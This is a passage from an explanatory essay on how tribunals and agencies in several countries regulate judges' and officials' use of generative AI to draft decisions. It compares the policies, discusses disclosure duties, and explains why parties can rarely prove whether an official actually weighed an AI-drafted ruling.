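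An official's signature may not be enough to make that official the decision-maker. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German company's automated calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when deciding on a loan. A similar argument could apply to a tool whose recommendations officials nearly always follow. The analogy is imperfect because a draft, unlike a numerical score, gives the official reasons to examine.

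The uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, helping authorities examine asylum and visa applications, and helping a judicial authority apply the law to facts. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, and improving something a person has already finished. Proofreading a ruling should therefore be exempt, but recommending its outcome should not. Writing reasons for an outcome the official has already chosen falls somewhere between the two.

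The Act requires agencies that use a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it. The system's design must help these overseers stay alert to automation bias and allow them to disregard its output. Agencies must also tell the people affected that the system is helping to make decisions about them, and for certain decisions those people have a right to an explanation of the system's role.

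These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency should check the amended text before relying on the later date. The original Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in service before the duties begin. Article 22 has applied since 2018, regardless of these dates.

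### What tribunals let their own members do

Several tribunals have adopted stricter rules than any the courts have required. The Texas State Office of Administrative Hearings (SOAH) is a central office that holds hearings for other state agencies. Its *SOAH Use of AI disclosure* prohibits using AI to analyse or decide cases, but allows staff to use it for routine research and to make written decisions more readable.

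Canada's Social Security Tribunal hears appeals about pensions, disability benefits and employment insurance. Under *The Social Security Tribunal's use of AI* (2026), in force since 9 July, members do not use AI to analyse evidence, explore issues, decide cases or write decisions. The tribunal does use it to proofread decisions, help translate them for publication and make informal transcripts, which members can check against the recording.

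Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal agencies' decisions, bars its non-judicial members from using generative AI for guidance on the outcome, to write any part of their reasons, or even for feedback on reasons they have already written. They may use it for general research if they check the results, but may not enter any case information. Kyrou (2026), a judge who sits on the tribunal, quotes the members' code of conduct, which sets these rules, in a speech from June.

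The judiciary of England and Wales regulates AI more by how much it influences a decision than by the task it performs. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, accepts AI that supports judges without replacing their decisions. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine an outcome or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, lists pilots that use AI for summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis. Judges must review, verify and approve every output, and may use only approved tools.

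The US immigration courts, which belong to the Department of Justice, had much less specific guidance in August 2025. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* (Owen, 2025), a memo from their acting director, deals mostly with parties and their lawyers. It neither bans generative AI nor requires anyone to disclose its use. A footnote warns adjudicators that any authorised use must meet their ethical duties and that improper use may lead to discipline. It also mentions two federal judges who withdrew opinions that summer after lawyers questioned their accuracy, though neither judge had confirmed that AI was responsible.

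| Body | Writing reasons | Polishing a finished decision | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hearings office | No AI in analysis or decision-making | Allowed | Routine research |
| Australia's review tribunal | Banned | Banned | Research without case data |
| Canada's Social Security Tribunal | Not used | Proofreading allowed | Captions, translation and informal transcripts |
| Judiciary of England and Wales | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Judge must approve the result | Pilots on summaries, chronologies and transcripts |
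| US immigration courts, August 2025 | No specific rule | No specific rule | Authorised tools only |

McNall's summaries would have broken the Australian code because he put case documents into the AI tool. Nevada's drafting tool would conflict with the policies of Texas, Australia and the Canadian tribunal because it analyses the evidence and writes the reasons. It might even conflict with the English position, depending on how much of the reasoning the referee did independently.

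A ban on particular tasks is easier to follow than a ban on displacing a judge's reasoning, because people usually know whether they asked a model to write a paragraph but may not know how much a draft affected their thinking. The Australian ban on feedback still has a drawback, because it prevents a member from asking whether a ruling has overlooked an exhibit. Kyrou defends the strictness by arguing that suggestions meant to improve clarity can change the legal meaning. For example, a suggestion might change "could have called the hotline" to "should have called the hotline".

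Quebec's Superior Court published a notice on language models in October 2023, mainly for lawyers and litigants, who must check what they file. The relevant guidance for the court's judges comes from the Canadian Judicial Council. Torys' *AI will not be judging you* explains the Council's position that AI cannot take over judges' exclusive responsibility for decisions. The Council oversees federally appointed judges, so its guidelines do not govern Quebec's administrative tribunals. Quebec does require public bodies to tell a person when they make a decision about that person exclusively by automated processing, but an agency could probably avoid this duty by having an official sign the decision.

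There is more disagreement about disclosure than about who should decide. English guidance generally does not require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, including any use of AI, and under New Zealand's guidance judges need not disclose using a chatbot. By contrast, guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, call for transparency when AI helps to draft decisions. Webber Wentzel reports that these guidelines give parties a right to know which parts AI assisted with.

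The Philippines may already have a binding rule that makes judges disclose whether AI helped with a judgment, although Webber Wentzel knew of no country with one. Cruz Marcelo, a Philippine law firm, describes a Supreme Court framework that requires disclosure "in appropriate instances". The user must name the tool, explain how and how much they used it, and confirm that they have kept the output for possible review. An investigator can then compare the saved output with the signed decision, which a general statement about AI would not allow.

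### Three drafts with the same words

Suppose the warehouse worker receives a ruling that denies her benefits because she never called the hotline. The ruling's text is the same in three versions of the case, but a model produced it at a different stage in each.

In one version, the referee decides after the hearing that the worker should have called, records that finding, has the model write the ruling, and checks the text. She is clearly the decision-maker. The weakness is that the model may add other reasons, such as the worker's failure to tell her supervisor which exit was blocked. If the evidence supports an added reason, the referee may leave it in, and the worker will receive a reason that played no part in the decision.

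In another version, the model writes a complete draft recommending denial. The referee compares it with her notes, replays part of the hearing, considers the other side and agrees. She is probably still the decision-maker, just as a veterans' judge is when signing a staff attorney's draft. *Haghshenas* supports this view, although Chinook, the tool in that case, did much less than this model. The main danger is that the draft leaves out a fact and she never considers it. She would still have made the decision, but unlawfully, even if she was always free to disagree with the tool.

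In the last version, the referee signs the ruling without opening the draft. She has improperly delegated the decision and failed to consider the case, even if every sentence in the draft is accurate. Some courts might let the ruling stand if any proper decision would have reached the same result, but a standard like good cause often allows more than one lawful outcome.

| | Written after the ruling | Recommends the outcome | Signed unread |
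|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The referee | The referee, if she weighed the case herself | Nobody with legal authority |
| Likeliest fault | A reason that was not hers | A relevant fact she never considered | Improper delegation |
| Best evidence | Her recorded findings, compared with the ruling | Notes she made before reading the draft | A log showing that she never opened it |

Real cases will fall between these versions. A referee may read the conclusion carefully and skim the findings. How much the skimming matters depends partly on what she already knows from the hearing, so the time she spends reviewing the draft is useful evidence of who made the decision, but it isn't conclusive.

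### Why a party can rarely prove which one happened

The worker has only the letter, which is identical in all three versions. The evidence that would distinguish the versions is in the referee's notes and memory and in the software's logs, and courts are reluctant to let a party examine any of these.

When the *Morgan* litigation returned to the US Supreme Court in 1941, the Court disapproved of a lower court's decision to let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record. It later held in *Overton Park* that where an official has made formal findings, a party needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before asking about the official's thinking. In South Africa, Webber Wentzel explains, a party needs cogent evidence to overcome the presumption that judges keep their oath. The drafting process, the most obvious source of such evidence, is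 confidential.

This secrecy lets officials try out arguments and drop them, and an agency could hardly function if every losing party could cross-examine the official who decided the case. But these reasons apply only if the official actually deliberated. A party who suspects otherwise can't get access to the file without evidence that is in the file. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, sees the same problem in the Chinook cases, where applicants must show how the tool affected a decision without having the information to do so.

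Courts partly avoid the difficulty by judging the reasons instead of the process. The applicant in *Mehrara* won this way without proving anything about Chinook. The approach works much less well when AI has drafted fluent reasons. Good reasons used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought about a case, because writing them took thought, but an official can now issue AI-drafted reasons without thinking about the case.

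Most suspected cases have come to light through mistakes or odd patterns. The South African father's lawyers checked the citations. Kémy Adé knew she had never done the control-panel wiring attributed to her. Thomas Elsbury, a British tax adviser, noticed that HMRC's letters rejecting claims for research tax relief were suspiciously uniform. As models improve, their drafts will contain fewer such clues, but officials could still be signing them unread. Better drafts may even make this more tempting, because fewer errors will get through when nobody checks.

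Elsbury's case shows another way to get information. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), he made a freedom of information request in December 2023. HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. It later declined to confirm or deny that it used AI at all. Craggs's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (2025) reports that the tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether and when it had used AI in rejecting claims, but did not find that it had.

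That took about 20 months, far too slow for a worker with 11 days to appeal. Such requests are more useful for showing an agency's general practice. Administrative Law Matters reaches a similar conclusion from *Mehrara* and suggests that critics rely on access-to-information requests and new legislation, since courts reviewing single decisions will rarely order more disclosure.

Canada now gives refused applicants somewhat more information. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* describes decision notes written by the officer who made the final decision. The department has sent these notes with most temporary residence refusals since July 2025 and most permanent residence refusals since May 2026. An applicant can check the notes against the file but can't tell from them whether the officer reached those conclusions or copied them from a tool.

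General assurances are even less useful. IRCC's *Question Period Note*, which contains the department's lines for answering questions in Parliament, states that IRCC does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". But Adé's refusal letter stated that generative AI had supported the processing of her application. If IRCC had kept the generated text and a record of what the officer opened, a court could have tested the letter's other claim, that an officer had verified the content.
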